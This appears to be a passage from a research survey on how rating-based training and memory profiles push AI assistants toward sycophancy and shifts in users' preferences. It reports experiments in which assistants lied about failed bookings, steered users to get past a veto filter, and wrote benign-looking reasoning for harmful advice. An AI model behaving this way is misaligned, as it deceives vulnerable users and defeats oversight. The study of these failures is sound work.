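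The other safeguard was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini reviewed the conversations before each round and removed those it judged harmful. The researchers tried a short prompt, a long list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced harm, but none was consistently the best. In the booking environment, the veto stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, even though GPT-4o-mini could see the tool's errors and had been instructed to treat hiding them as deception.

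Filtering failed in two ways. In the booking and advice environments, the reviewing model missed the subtler steering, so those conversations stayed in the training data. In the therapy and political environments, it removed most openly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones that passed. A training set that passes review is therefore not enough to show that the resulting model is safe.

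Standard tests missed much of the change. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. Another checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to have written it. A toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences. Training on exploitable feedback often had no effect on these scores, even when every user was vulnerable. When 2 percent of users in the therapy environment were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The tests included nothing like a user with a gambling problem asking for permission to continue. The learned behavior did carry over to another environment, as a model trained to give risky advice also lied about bookings when the researchers moved it to the booking environment.

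The researchers also asked a model trained with users of whom 10 percent were vulnerable to write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Training had not rewarded the written reasoning, and such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. Someone who read the reasoning to check for manipulation could easily conclude that the assistant meant well.

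### What simulated users cannot show

The simulated ratings depended on the researchers' instructions. In one sub-environment, the instructions said that a vulnerable user wanted the chatbot to support a decision to overspend. The experiments show what a model may learn if some real people rate this way, but not how many do. A model trained against another language model may also exploit that model's quirks, which people might not share.

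Simulated users also never face consequences after the conversation, such as arriving at an airport without a ticket or falling further into debt. The main experiments ended after one or two replies. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not rise significantly above the level in shorter ones. They attribute this to the weakness of their training method. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about slow influence over weeks or months, when an incentive to change preferences should matter most.

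Williams and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with real users, because it would have been expensive and, in settings like these, possibly unethical. They instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism with real people, but not the most extreme results.

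### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two explanations, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer one, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favor agreeable replies and had probably amplified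 the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Before launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and got good results on measures that included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch, and it released the update based on the user results. As the last section explained, a company can reward a behavior by choosing the version that performs best, whatever each version was trained to do. Here, OpenAI relied partly on the same kind of rating for both training and selection, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting a fault that the ratings had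 encouraged.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials looked good, and to add sycophancy tests to its reviews. It also planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It kept using user feedback, which it still described as critical to its decisions.

*Who's in Charge?* is a January 2026 paper by two academics and two researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. It describes human feedback as still central to the later stages of training, though developers now often add synthetic data based on written rules for a model's behavior. It also warns that most preference data records what people want in the short term, and calls for research on training that takes account of how users fare later.

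### How real users rate disempowering conversations

The same researchers analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs or lead them to hand over value judgments, personal decisions, or actions to Claude. They call this disempowerment potential because a transcript rarely shows whether the harm occurred. The most common severe kind, the potential to create false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

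The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms were rated thumbs-up more often than average. This does not show that users liked them because of that potential, since users chose whether to leave a rating, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. But the potential for harm evidently did not bother users enough to lower their ratings.

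Users gave far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average when the transcript suggested that they had acted against their own values or adopted value judgments that were not their own. This is partly a result of the method, because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify such cases. In one typical case, a user sent a message that Claude had written and then regretted sending it. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up ratings than average, probably because they did not know that the beliefs were false. A low rating can therefore reveal harm that a user has noticed, but not harm that also changes how the user judges the assistant.

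As the first section described, these researchers tested a preference model and found no strong general preference for disempowering replies. They used the 360 invented openings most likely to elicit such replies. Letting the model choose among as many as 32 replies to each opening barely changed the share that were disempowering. The model thus favored disempowering replies less than the thumbs data might suggest, but it did little to filter them out. The program that classified the replies was inconsistent, and the researchers caution that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured.

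### What people say they want and what they reward

Users' ratings can also differ from what they say they want before an assistant has had much chance to influence them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed data from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said how much they valued seven qualities in an AI response, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then held a median of six conversations each. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated the answers on a 100-point scale, giving 29,347 rated responses from 21 models.

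Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had no question about it. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase in length of one standard deviation went with about 5.6 more points. Lists and headings went with about 2 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with about 2 fewer. Warnings and caveats made almost no difference, though participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average. This does not necessarily contradict their stated priorities, since warnings also had little to do with how safe they judged an answer to be. Participants judged longer answers to be more factual, but the researchers did not check whether they were.

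Chen and colleagues found that participants who said they valued a quality highly did not give noticeably higher ratings to answers with more of the text features meant to represent it, but did give higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on that quality. Specific requests were more informative about length, as people who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave less credit for length in others.

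Personal information added little to predictions of which answer someone would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike picked the preferred answer in 65.8 percent of pairs. The most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group raised it by 1.11 points. People differed consistently in some respects, especially in how much they valued length, but a handful of conversations was too few to estimate one person's tastes reliably. A provider may therefore gain little from per-user feedback when histories are short. The data come from old models and paid participants in short sessions, so longer use might make personal ratings more valuable.

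The study suggests that comparing users' stated preferences with their feedback is not a reliable way to detect induced preference shifts. If users tell a company that they want brief, factual answers and then reward long ones, the assistant may not have changed what they want, because the two measures could have disagreed from the start.

### Choosing which ratings to train on

A developer first has to decide whose ratings count. Users know what they wanted, and they may later find out whether they got it. Paid annotators usually know neither, but a model that knows nothing about its annotator cannot tailor a reply to that person's weaknesses. When users like a reply that annotators consider harmful, the developer should read the conversation before training on it. Average ratings can hide harm to a small group, since the assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment treated 98 percent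 of its users well. Developers therefore need to check results separately for small groups, using the kinds of conversations the model saw in training.

The group of people who rate conversations may also change over time. In the Claude feedback data, conversations with disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why. Better models may have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation made up a larger share of those rated. A reward based on voluntary ratings can therefore change even if no user's opinion of the assistant changes.

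Asking users for a rating a week later would catch many errors that immediate ratings miss. A user who rates a booking immediately cannot know that it failed, and someone who has just received a message to send to an ex-partner does not yet know how it will go. But OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction also lengthens the horizon, which can reward an assistant for making its users easier to satisfy. Late questions are safer when they concern particular events, such as whether the ticket worked or whether the user would send the same message again. General satisfaction after months of use depends on both the quality of the help and any change in the user's standards, and a single score cannot separate them.

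Some user ratings should not be training targets. Where a system's own records show whether a task succeeded, as with a booking, the reward should be based on those records, because users who believe a false confirmation rate it as highly as a real one. Ratings given after a user follows the assistant's advice on drugs, gambling or medication are also poor targets, because the advice may have caused the user's mood at the time of rating. Ratings from users in crisis call for the same caution, since these users may reward reassurance that makes things worse. Excluding such ratings is only a partial remedy, because harmful behavior learned in one environment appeared in another.

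Developers can still use these ratings to look for problems. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a person can investigate the complaint without turning it into a reward. The same applies to any measure meant to show whether users have changed, such as a later survey about regret. If the developer trains on the survey, or uses its results to choose between model versions, the assistant may get better at making users say they are satisfied, and the survey will no longer be an independent check.

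## Deciding what an assistant should remember about a user

Training on ratings changes the model, but an assistant can also adapt to one person without changing its model, by keeping a memory profile. The profile is a set of notes about the user. After a conversation, a program (usually another language model) extracts what seems worth keeping and stores it. When the user returns, the system adds the notes, or those that look relevant, to the model's input. The program then updates the profile based on how the user reacts to the reply, perhaps with a follow-up question or an objection.

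Suppose a user asks once about low-carb meals. The assistant notes this and suggests low-carb recipes the next few times food comes up. The user asks about those recipes because they are on the screen, and the profile soon records a strong interest in low-carb cooking. The assistant's own suggestions produced most of the evidence for that interest, so this is a small case of auto-induced distributional shift.

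### When the loop becomes an incentive

A simple model shows how far a profile can drift by chance. A user likes cooking and cycling equally and will discuss either. The profile starts with one note on each. In each conversation, the assistant picks a topic at random, with probability proportional to the number of notes on it, and the system then adds another note on that topic. In this process, known as a Pólya urn, the share of notes about cooking is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. For half of such users, more than three-quarters of the notes will end up on one topic, although their tastes never change.

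This loop reinforces itself, but nothing in it rewards the system for the outcome. The model reads the notes as context and is not trained, and the profile is as likely to drift toward cooking as toward cycling, regardless of which taste is easier to satisfy. The drift could still affect the user, since someone who hears only about cycling may lose interest in cooking.

An assistant's memory can create an incentive to change what users want when some part of the system learns from their reactions which notes, or which ways of using them, score higher. A developer might build a reward model for each user that predicts that person's ratings, and use it to train the assistant or select its replies. The system might instead decide which notes to include with a bandit, an algorithm that tries several options and gradually favors those that have earned the most reward. A product team can create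 the same incentive by testing several rules for what to remember and keeping the one with the highest satisfaction. As with recommenders, the incentive depends on the period the score covers. A score that covers a month of use can favor notes that make the user easier to please by the end of the month.

A tester can run many copies of one simulated user to distinguish a feedback loop from steering. With the loop alone, the copies' profiles should scatter. If they converge on the profile that earns the best ratings, the system may be steering. The model can also have leanings from earlier training, so the tester needs a comparison run in which nothing learns from the ratings.

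### How replies change when a model has notes

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how real information about users affects sycophancy. They had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten questions adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, all from cases where the forum had decided that they had. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile extracted from those conversations. GPT-4o judged a reply sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

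| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

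GPT 5.1 did not become more agreeable in either condition, so memory does not have to have that effect. Llama 4 Scout's result is hard to interpret because the model produced nonsense when given 38 percent of the students' conversations, and the researchers left those cases out. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the notes. Even conversations that had nothing to do with the user raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

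The researchers also had two of the models explain policies on ten political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access to a student's conversations did not raise these ratings overall, but it raised them by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the model had accurately inferred the student's politics.

### What extraction leaves out

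To find out which step of the loop causes the problem, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at Writer, a company that sells AI products to businesses, built a benchmark called MIST in *Recalling Too Well*. In its invented conversations, a user expresses a mistaken view about science, medicine or morality, and the model then answers a question that this view would lead it to get wrong. The researchers counted how often a model switched to the answer matching the user's mistake on questions it had answered correctly with no context.

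On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 percent of the time when it read the whole conversation. When it read notes from commercial memory systems instead, it switched 18.1 percent of the time with Zep, 34.3 percent with MemOS and 41.2 percent with Mem0. On science and medicine, the rate rose only from 1.1 percent to between 2.6 and 3.7 percent. The other four models also became more sycophantic with memory.

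Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, because it tends to save the user's mistake and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the switching rate on moral questions was 43.7 percent when the assistant had supported the mistake and 42.1 percent when it had argued against it. Zep's notes keep more of what the assistant said, and its rates in the same two cases were 24.8 and 15.7 percent. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9 percent.

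Extraction does not explain the whole effect. When the researchers gave a model the full conversation with the wording that normally introduces stored memories, it switched its answer on 21.4 percent of moral questions, compared with 12.6 percent with minimal wording. As in the study of the students, how the system presents the information seems to matter as well as what it contains. Notes from Mem0 made the model follow the user more closely, whether the user was right or wrong. When the user was right, the model corrected its answers to 86.7 percent of the moral questions it had first answered wrongly.

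### Benchmarks that look for memory failures

An assistant can also use what it remembers where it isn't relevant. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions where stored notes should not influence the answer, such as a health question from a user whose notes describe their schooling. Irrelevant notes affected the median model's replies to 53 percent of these questions. On a separate set that tested whether notes made models agree unduly with the user, the median failure rate was about 98 percent.

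Ordinary users would see these failures less often, because the researchers searched in a way that favored questions on which models failed, and counted a model as failing if any one of its three replies did. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models. Irrelevant notes affected GPT-5.2's replies to only 4 percent of questions, but the model failed to make full use of relevant notes on 23 percent of the questions that needed them. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 18 and 2 percent. A developer who tested only the effect of irrelevant notes would choose GPT-5.2 and miss its more frequent failure to use relevant ones.

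*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,700 items, both without memory and with four memory systems. The items covered irrelevant references, sycophancy, and giving nearly the same answer to different questions. Scores were 26.2 to 61.1 percent lower with memory than without it. The comparison favors an assistant with no memory, since most of the questions did not call for personal information. But the memory systems also retrieved notes when nothing in the profile related to the question. The models then gave those notes more than twice as much attention as the question, relative to length. Attention measures how strongly a model weights each part of its input, and is only a rough guide to what shaped the reply.

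*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a profile of the user's traits separately from that of retrieved past conversations, testing 13 models on about 3,000 cases. On its 100-point scale of resistance to sycophancy, GPT-5.4 scored 76.2 with no personal information, 72.9 with retrieved conversations and 10.3 with a profile. With no personal information, GPT-5.4's replies to users seeking advice included 87 percent of the options that would be useful to them, compared with 66 percent with retrieved conversations and 34 percent with a profile. This narrowing is the result most relevant to preference change, because people are less likely to develop a taste for things they never hear about. However, the profiles were unusually complete, with all ten traits filled in, and the tests do not capture what users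 do afterward.

Some of the agreement in these studies may be appropriate, because users are sometimes right. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), therefore counted only cases in which a model agreed with a claim it should have questioned. The team looked for the source of such agreement at three stages. In three datasets of human judgments, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Next, the team trained a small model with automated graders. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time when the graders rewarded values such as supportiveness, compared with 36.9 percent when they rewarded the opposite values. The team had picked values likely to produce such an effect.

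Personalization had the largest effect of the three. Across 14 models, a one-paragraph profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile describing someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the user and the notes. The profile had less effect when a long technical conversation came between it and the question.

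Short profiles generally did more harm than longer records. This held for three of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested, the sycophancy scores in Wang and colleagues' study, and the 14-model average in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that a profile lists a person's traits and opinions but leaves out the circumstances and objections that surrounded them in conversation.

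None of these studies shows that anyone's preferences changed. Jain and colleagues did not ask their students whether their views had changed, and the other five studies used invented or reconstructed users. All of them tested only single passes through the loop, from a fixed set of notes to a reply. An induced preference shift would appear in the later steps, when a person reacts to the reply and the system updates the profile. To detect one, researchers have to follow people over time.

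### Whether users prefer replies written with memory

If users reliably preferred replies that drew on their notes, any system trained or selected on satisfaction would learn to use the notes more. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of this with 87 people, who built profiles from their own ChatGPT histories. Each person compared pairs of replies to questions they had asked, one written with their notes and one without. When the model was told to use notes where relevant, participants preferred the reply written with notes 38.7 percent of the time and the reply without them 41.9 percent, and rated the two about the same in the remaining cases. The analysis covered 821 judgments across all the instructions tested, and chance could easily produce a 3.2-point gap even if all of them had come from this instruction.

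When models were instructed to use personal information as much as possible, the preference for replies with memory fell to 34.6 percent, while the preference for replies without it was 49.3 percent. Under the ordinary instructions, participants preferred replies with memory from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but preferred replies without memory from Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 59.5 to 30.7 percent. The study used pairs selected because memory made a large difference, so the figures do not describe everyday use. When ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later, they chose the same side only 68 percent of the time.

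These results weaken the idea that user ratings will always push an assistant toward heavier personalization. But automated evaluators chose the replies with memory substantially more often than the participants did, so a company that uses a language model to stand in for its users could personalize more than those users want. A simple reward model trained on the participants' judgments predicted clear preferences correctly 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for a language model acting as judge. Using such a reward model as a training target would give the assistant an incentive to use each person's notes in whatever way wins approval.

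### What to record, and for how long

Many of these problems begin when a system stores different kinds of information as though they were all facts about the user. A designer can separate these kinds and give each its own rules, as in this scheme.

| Kind of entry | Example | When to use it | When to drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Asked on May 3 for short answers | Whenever it applies | When the user withdraws it |
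| Personal fact | Reported a peanut allergy on May 9 | Whenever it changes the correct answer | When the user corrects it |
| Stated belief | Said on June 2 that a supplement cures colds; the assistant disagreed | To continue that conversation | After a few weeks |
| Inferred trait | Seems to like reassurance | Rarely, and as a guess | Soon, unless the user confirms it |

The entry for a belief includes the assistant's reply because leaving it out made the results so much worse in the MIST tests. Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies with Mem0, whose rate of switching on moral questions was 41.0 percent in this experiment. Warning the model that notes may contain misconceptions reduced the rate to 26.5 percent. Including the assistant's side of the conversation in extraction reduced it to 20.3 percent, and replacing the notes with summaries of both sides reduced it to 12.8 percent. The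 last two methods also slightly improved recall of past conversations on a separate test. But including the assistant's side often led Mem0 to record the correction as the user's opinion, and the summaries could not reconcile old information with new. The researchers recommend developing extraction that keeps the two speakers' positions separate.

Inferred traits need the most caution because they can be wrong. When Jain and colleagues had models describe the students' politics, Claude Sonnet 4 was accurate or somewhat accurate for 45 percent of them and GPT 4.1 Mini for 71 percent. Letting inferences expire gradually limits how long such mistakes last. A system might halve an inference's weight every 30 days, leaving an eighth after 90 days. Requests should not expire in this way. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, would lose the help she wanted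 if her instruction faded.

### Keeping the assistant's influence out of the evidence

Letting notes expire will not help if the assistant keeps renewing them. If it suggests cycling 90 times and cooking 10 times, and the user takes up half the suggestions of each kind, the profile will count 45 signs of interest in cycling and 5 in cooking. Dividing each count by the number of suggestions shows that the user likes both equally. This correction would prevent the drift in the urn example, but it requires the system to record what it offered as well as how the user responded.

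If the 90 suggestions made the user keener on cycling, the correction cannot detect that induced preference shift. It helps to give more weight to topics that the user raises without prompting, and to answer a small random share of suitable questions without the profile. The system should also keep dated copies of old profiles, so that a reviewer can see whether a taste appeared before or after the assistant began promoting it. If the user now loves cycling, the assistant should help with it, but should not treat the new enthusiasm as proof that its earlier suggestions suited the user.

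This matters most for methods meant to track changing preferences. The training method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, for example, updates the model from a user's responses as they arrive. If the assistant influenced some of those responses, that influence becomes part of the model's weights, where nobody can read or delete it as they could a note. A developer using such a method should keep the log of prompted and unprompted responses outside the model, and exclude prompted responses from training when they concern tastes the assistant has been promoting.

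Users should be able to see, correct and delete their notes. Jain and colleagues also suggest showing which notes influenced a reply and letting users choose how much the assistant personalizes. These controls work well for plain errors, such as a note that a former vegetarian still avoids meat, but less well for a taste the assistant helped create, because the user will probably agree that the note is accurate. Showing the date and conversation behind each note gives the user a chance to notice where the taste came from.

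### When to leave the profile out

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a system may need to withhold a user's profile when a question calls for factual correction or justified disagreement. The same approach makes sense for contested political and moral questions, where a profile can bias an explanation toward what the user already thinks. But withholding everything would be dangerous if someone with a peanut allergy asked whether a sauce was safe. A useful test is whether the correct answer would change if a stored detail about the user were false. Whether the sauce is safe for the user depends on the allergy, but whether a supplement works doesn't depend on the user's belief in it.

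Simple filters do not make this distinction well. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that passed on only notes whose wording was similar enough to the question. At the strictest setting, average failures from irrelevant notes fell from 50 percent to zero, and sycophancy failures fell from 88 to 14 percent. But the models failed on 97 percent of the questions that needed memory, up from 20 percent. When a second language model chose the notes instead, failures from irrelevant notes fell to 31 percent and sycophancy hardly changed.

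Asking the model to decide for itself has also had mixed results. Wang and colleagues had models consider, before answering, whether the personal information was necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personal references rose from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100. But the share of useful options included in GPT-5.4-mini's replies rose only from 39 to 45 percent, compared with 87 percent when it had no personal information. The model had already read the profile, and deciding not to mention it did not remove its influence. For factual and contested questions, it is therefore safer to filter the notes before the model sees them.

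## Measuring whether users' preferences have moved

Dated copies of a memory profile can show that a user became interested in cycling after the assistant began suggesting it, but not that the suggestions created the interest, because the user might have taken up cycling anyway. To show that a system caused a lasting preference shift, a researcher needs evidence that the user now wants something different, that the user would not have changed in the same way without the system, and that the difference remains after the user stops using the system. Without evidence that the change lasts, a passing mood or a habit of picking whatever is on the screen could be mistaken for a new preference.

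### What logs leave out

Companies already keep detailed records of what their users do, which are a natural place to look for preference shifts. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan et al., 2026) used more than a million social media events from a 30-day period to build a benchmark for personal assistants. It sorted 1,554 trajectories, each tracing a user's interest in one category of content. It labeled 77 percent "reinforced", meaning the user kept returning to the category. Interest faded in 13 percent, grew in 8 percent, and came in a short burst in about 1 percent.

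Here, "reinforced" describes only repeated engagement and doesn't imply that something strengthened the interest. Someone who has gardened for twenty years could produce such a trajectory, and so could someone whose feed created the interest last month. We therefore can't infer from the 77 percent figure who or what, if anything, strengthened the interest.

The figure is also a poor estimate of how stable people's tastes are. The underlying dataset protects privacy by pooling the histories of about ten people with similar interests and resampling from the pool to build each artificial user, so no trajectory follows a real individual. Jiang and colleagues counted only sustained trajectories, which favors lasting interests. Nearly 64 percent of the events were posts the user had skipped, perhaps out of dislike or in a hurry. These limits matter less for the benchmark's purpose, which includes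 testing whether an assistant detects when an interest has expired.

Even a complete log would record only what people did with the system running, not what they would have done without it. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses years of Amazon book recommendations to track Barrier-to-Exit, a measure meant to capture how hard a recommender makes it for users to change their preferences. A rise in such a measure could come from a new algorithm, new customers, or a different catalog. Researchers can train models on logs to forecast preference shifts, but they need an experiment to check the forecasts.

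Asking users whether a system has changed them does not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may misunderstand how the system works and that the question may prompt them to say yes.

### A test that could show a shift

Suppose an assistant helps people plan their free time. It can suggest many films to stream but only a few local events, so it would earn better ratings from users who preferred to stay at home. Its developer wants to know whether the assistant's memory is shifting users toward that preference.

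Before the trial, a separate survey team offers each participant a series of choices between rewards of equal price, such as a month of streaming or a concert ticket. The team then delivers one of the chosen rewards, which gives participants a reason to answer truthfully. The assistant must not see the questions or the answers, and, as with a survey about regret, the developer should not use the answers to train the assistant or to choose between versions of it.

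The developer then assigns participants at random to three groups. One uses the assistant with memory, one uses it without memory, and one gets no assistant until the trial ends. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of memory. The assistant may also influence both of those groups in the same way, which only a comparison with the waiting group would reveal. The waiting group also shows how much people's tastes changed for other reasons, such as the season.

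After three months, the survey team repeats the choices. The developer then withdraws the assistant from everyone for a month, and the team offers the choices a third time. The team should follow up with people who quit as well as those who stayed, to avoid the mistake of the simulated news site that surveyed only its remaining readers. At the end, the team can show participants their first and last answers and ask which they stand by. Their replies give some evidence of whether they endorse the change.

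Carroll and colleagues note that outside researchers need the owner's permission to run such a trial on a commercial product, and that owners seldom give it because the results could damage their reputation.

### How many people the test needs

For a comparison of two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where *n* is the number of people per group and *d* is the size of the shift in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a shift that does not exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. To detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the trial needs about 1,570 people per group, or 4,710 for the three groups above. A shift of that size would move the average user from the middle of the comparison group to about its 54th percentile. That is hardly noticeable in one person, but it could matter across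 millions of users.

The number changes a great deal with the circumstances.

| What the trial faces | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| A shift of 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 |
| The same shift, with a good measurement before the trial | 800 |
| The same shift, when only 39 percent of participants can be analyzed | 4,060 |
| Half the shift remaining after withdrawal | 6,280 |
| A full standard deviation, but in only 2 percent of users | 39,240 |

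The second row assumes a correlation of 0.7 between measurements before and after the trial, which lets the analyst remove much of the variation between people. The third uses the retention rate from the longest chatbot trial described below. The fourth shows that a trial large enough to detect a change may be too small to tell whether the change lasts.

The last row matters because, in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, an assistant learned to harm only the 2 percent of users who were vulnerable. If researchers could identify such people beforehand, they would need fewer than 20 in each group. Otherwise, a severe effect on a few people would appear only as a tiny average effect across all users.

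If a trial with 1,570 people per group measures an average difference of zero, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to +0.07 standard deviations. Larger average shifts are unlikely, but a small share of users may still have shifted a lot.

### Attitudes, choices and preferences

Most experiments measure attitudes or choices. An attitude is an evaluation, such as how warmly someone feels toward a political party. A choice is what someone picks from the available options. A preference here means what someone would pick if the options and information were held fixed. A recommender can therefore change people's choices without changing their preferences, by altering which options they see or what they know about those options.

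*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment that separated these effects by asking people what they believed about films as well as recording what they watched. The researchers randomized which films were recommended and concluded that recommendations worked in large part by providing information. Someone who learns that a film is a comedy and then watches it may already have wanted to watch a comedy.

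Retail experiments raise the same difficulty. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a randomized field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations led individual shoppers to buy a wider variety of products. Variety across the store fell, because the recommendations guided similar shoppers to the same items. The experiment shows that recommendations change purchases, but we cannot tell from it whether shoppers would have kept their new habits without the recommendations.

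Older work came closer to measuring taste itself. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In two of them, people saw a system's predicted rating for a television program and rated the program themselves immediately after watching it. Their ratings moved toward the prediction, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) studied whether other ways of displaying ratings could reduce this bias.

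Participants rated the program right after watching it, so the experiments can't show whether the prediction changed their enjoyment, their use of the rating scale, or what they would watch a month later. They do show that a system can contaminate the measurement. If a product displays "you'll love this" above an item and then asks for a rating, the rating partly reflects the label. The survey team in the trial above should therefore never show participants the system's predictions.

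### Persuasion and repeated conversations

Studies of chatbots have mostly measured whether a conversation changes someone's opinion or intentions. Akbulut and colleagues review several of them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had people discuss political issues with AI systems. They found that tailoring arguments to a person's demographics or starting opinion added little to persuasion compared with using a larger model, training it differently or telling it to use particular rhetorical strategies. Matz and colleagues (2024) found a stronger effect from written messages matched to people's psychological profiles. People found these messages more persuasive than generic ones, and the messages had more influence on outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute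 conversation.

These results show that AI can influence attitudes and decisions, and that personalization sometimes adds to the effect. But a person can change their opinion of a tax policy without changing what they want from government, because a good argument can change which policy they think is likely to deliver it.

In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial, people had repeated conversations with a chatbot about relationship advice. The chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions for the memory group, a profile drawn from a questionnaire for a second group, and nothing about the user for the control group. Neither form of personalization had much effect on how close people felt to the chatbot or made them accept more of its impossible suggestions. After five days, the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before,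 but the questionnaire group did not show the same decline for friends and experts.

The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations. With about 330 people per group, a simple comparison would detect a shift of 0.1 only about a quarter of the time, so the null results are evidence against large effects of personalization but only weak evidence against small ones. The trial can't show how much the conversations themselves changed people, because all three groups used a chatbot, or whether any change lasted, because the measurements ended with the fifth session.

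In the trial's first session, people in the memory group were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than those in the control group, by 0.35 standard deviations, although the chatbot had no memories yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this was because its instructions told it to personalize. A trial of memory should give both versions the same instructions as far as possible, so that they differ only in the memories.

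### Whom people want to talk to

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured something closer to a preference. In two laboratory experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Regardless of their choice, the researchers randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Afterward, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

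A short chat with an AI appears to have increased the desire for another only slightly. The paper reports that among the 529 people analyzed who talked to the AI, the share choosing the AI rose from about 68 percent beforehand to 70 percent afterward. Among the 415 who talked to a stranger, that share fell from about 62 to 45.5 percent. Most of the gap between the groups afterward therefore comes from people who became more willing to talk to a stranger after trying it. The comparison is approximate because the two questions differed slightly, with the later one asking about a future experience.

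People who talked to the AI also rated its emotional support about 0.9 standard deviations higher than they had expected. They may have wanted the same thing from a listener as before and learned that an AI could provide more of it than they thought. Many users would endorse that correction. To distinguish it from a change in preferences, a trial could let everyone try both kinds of listener before it begins, so that later changes are less likely to come from first impressions.

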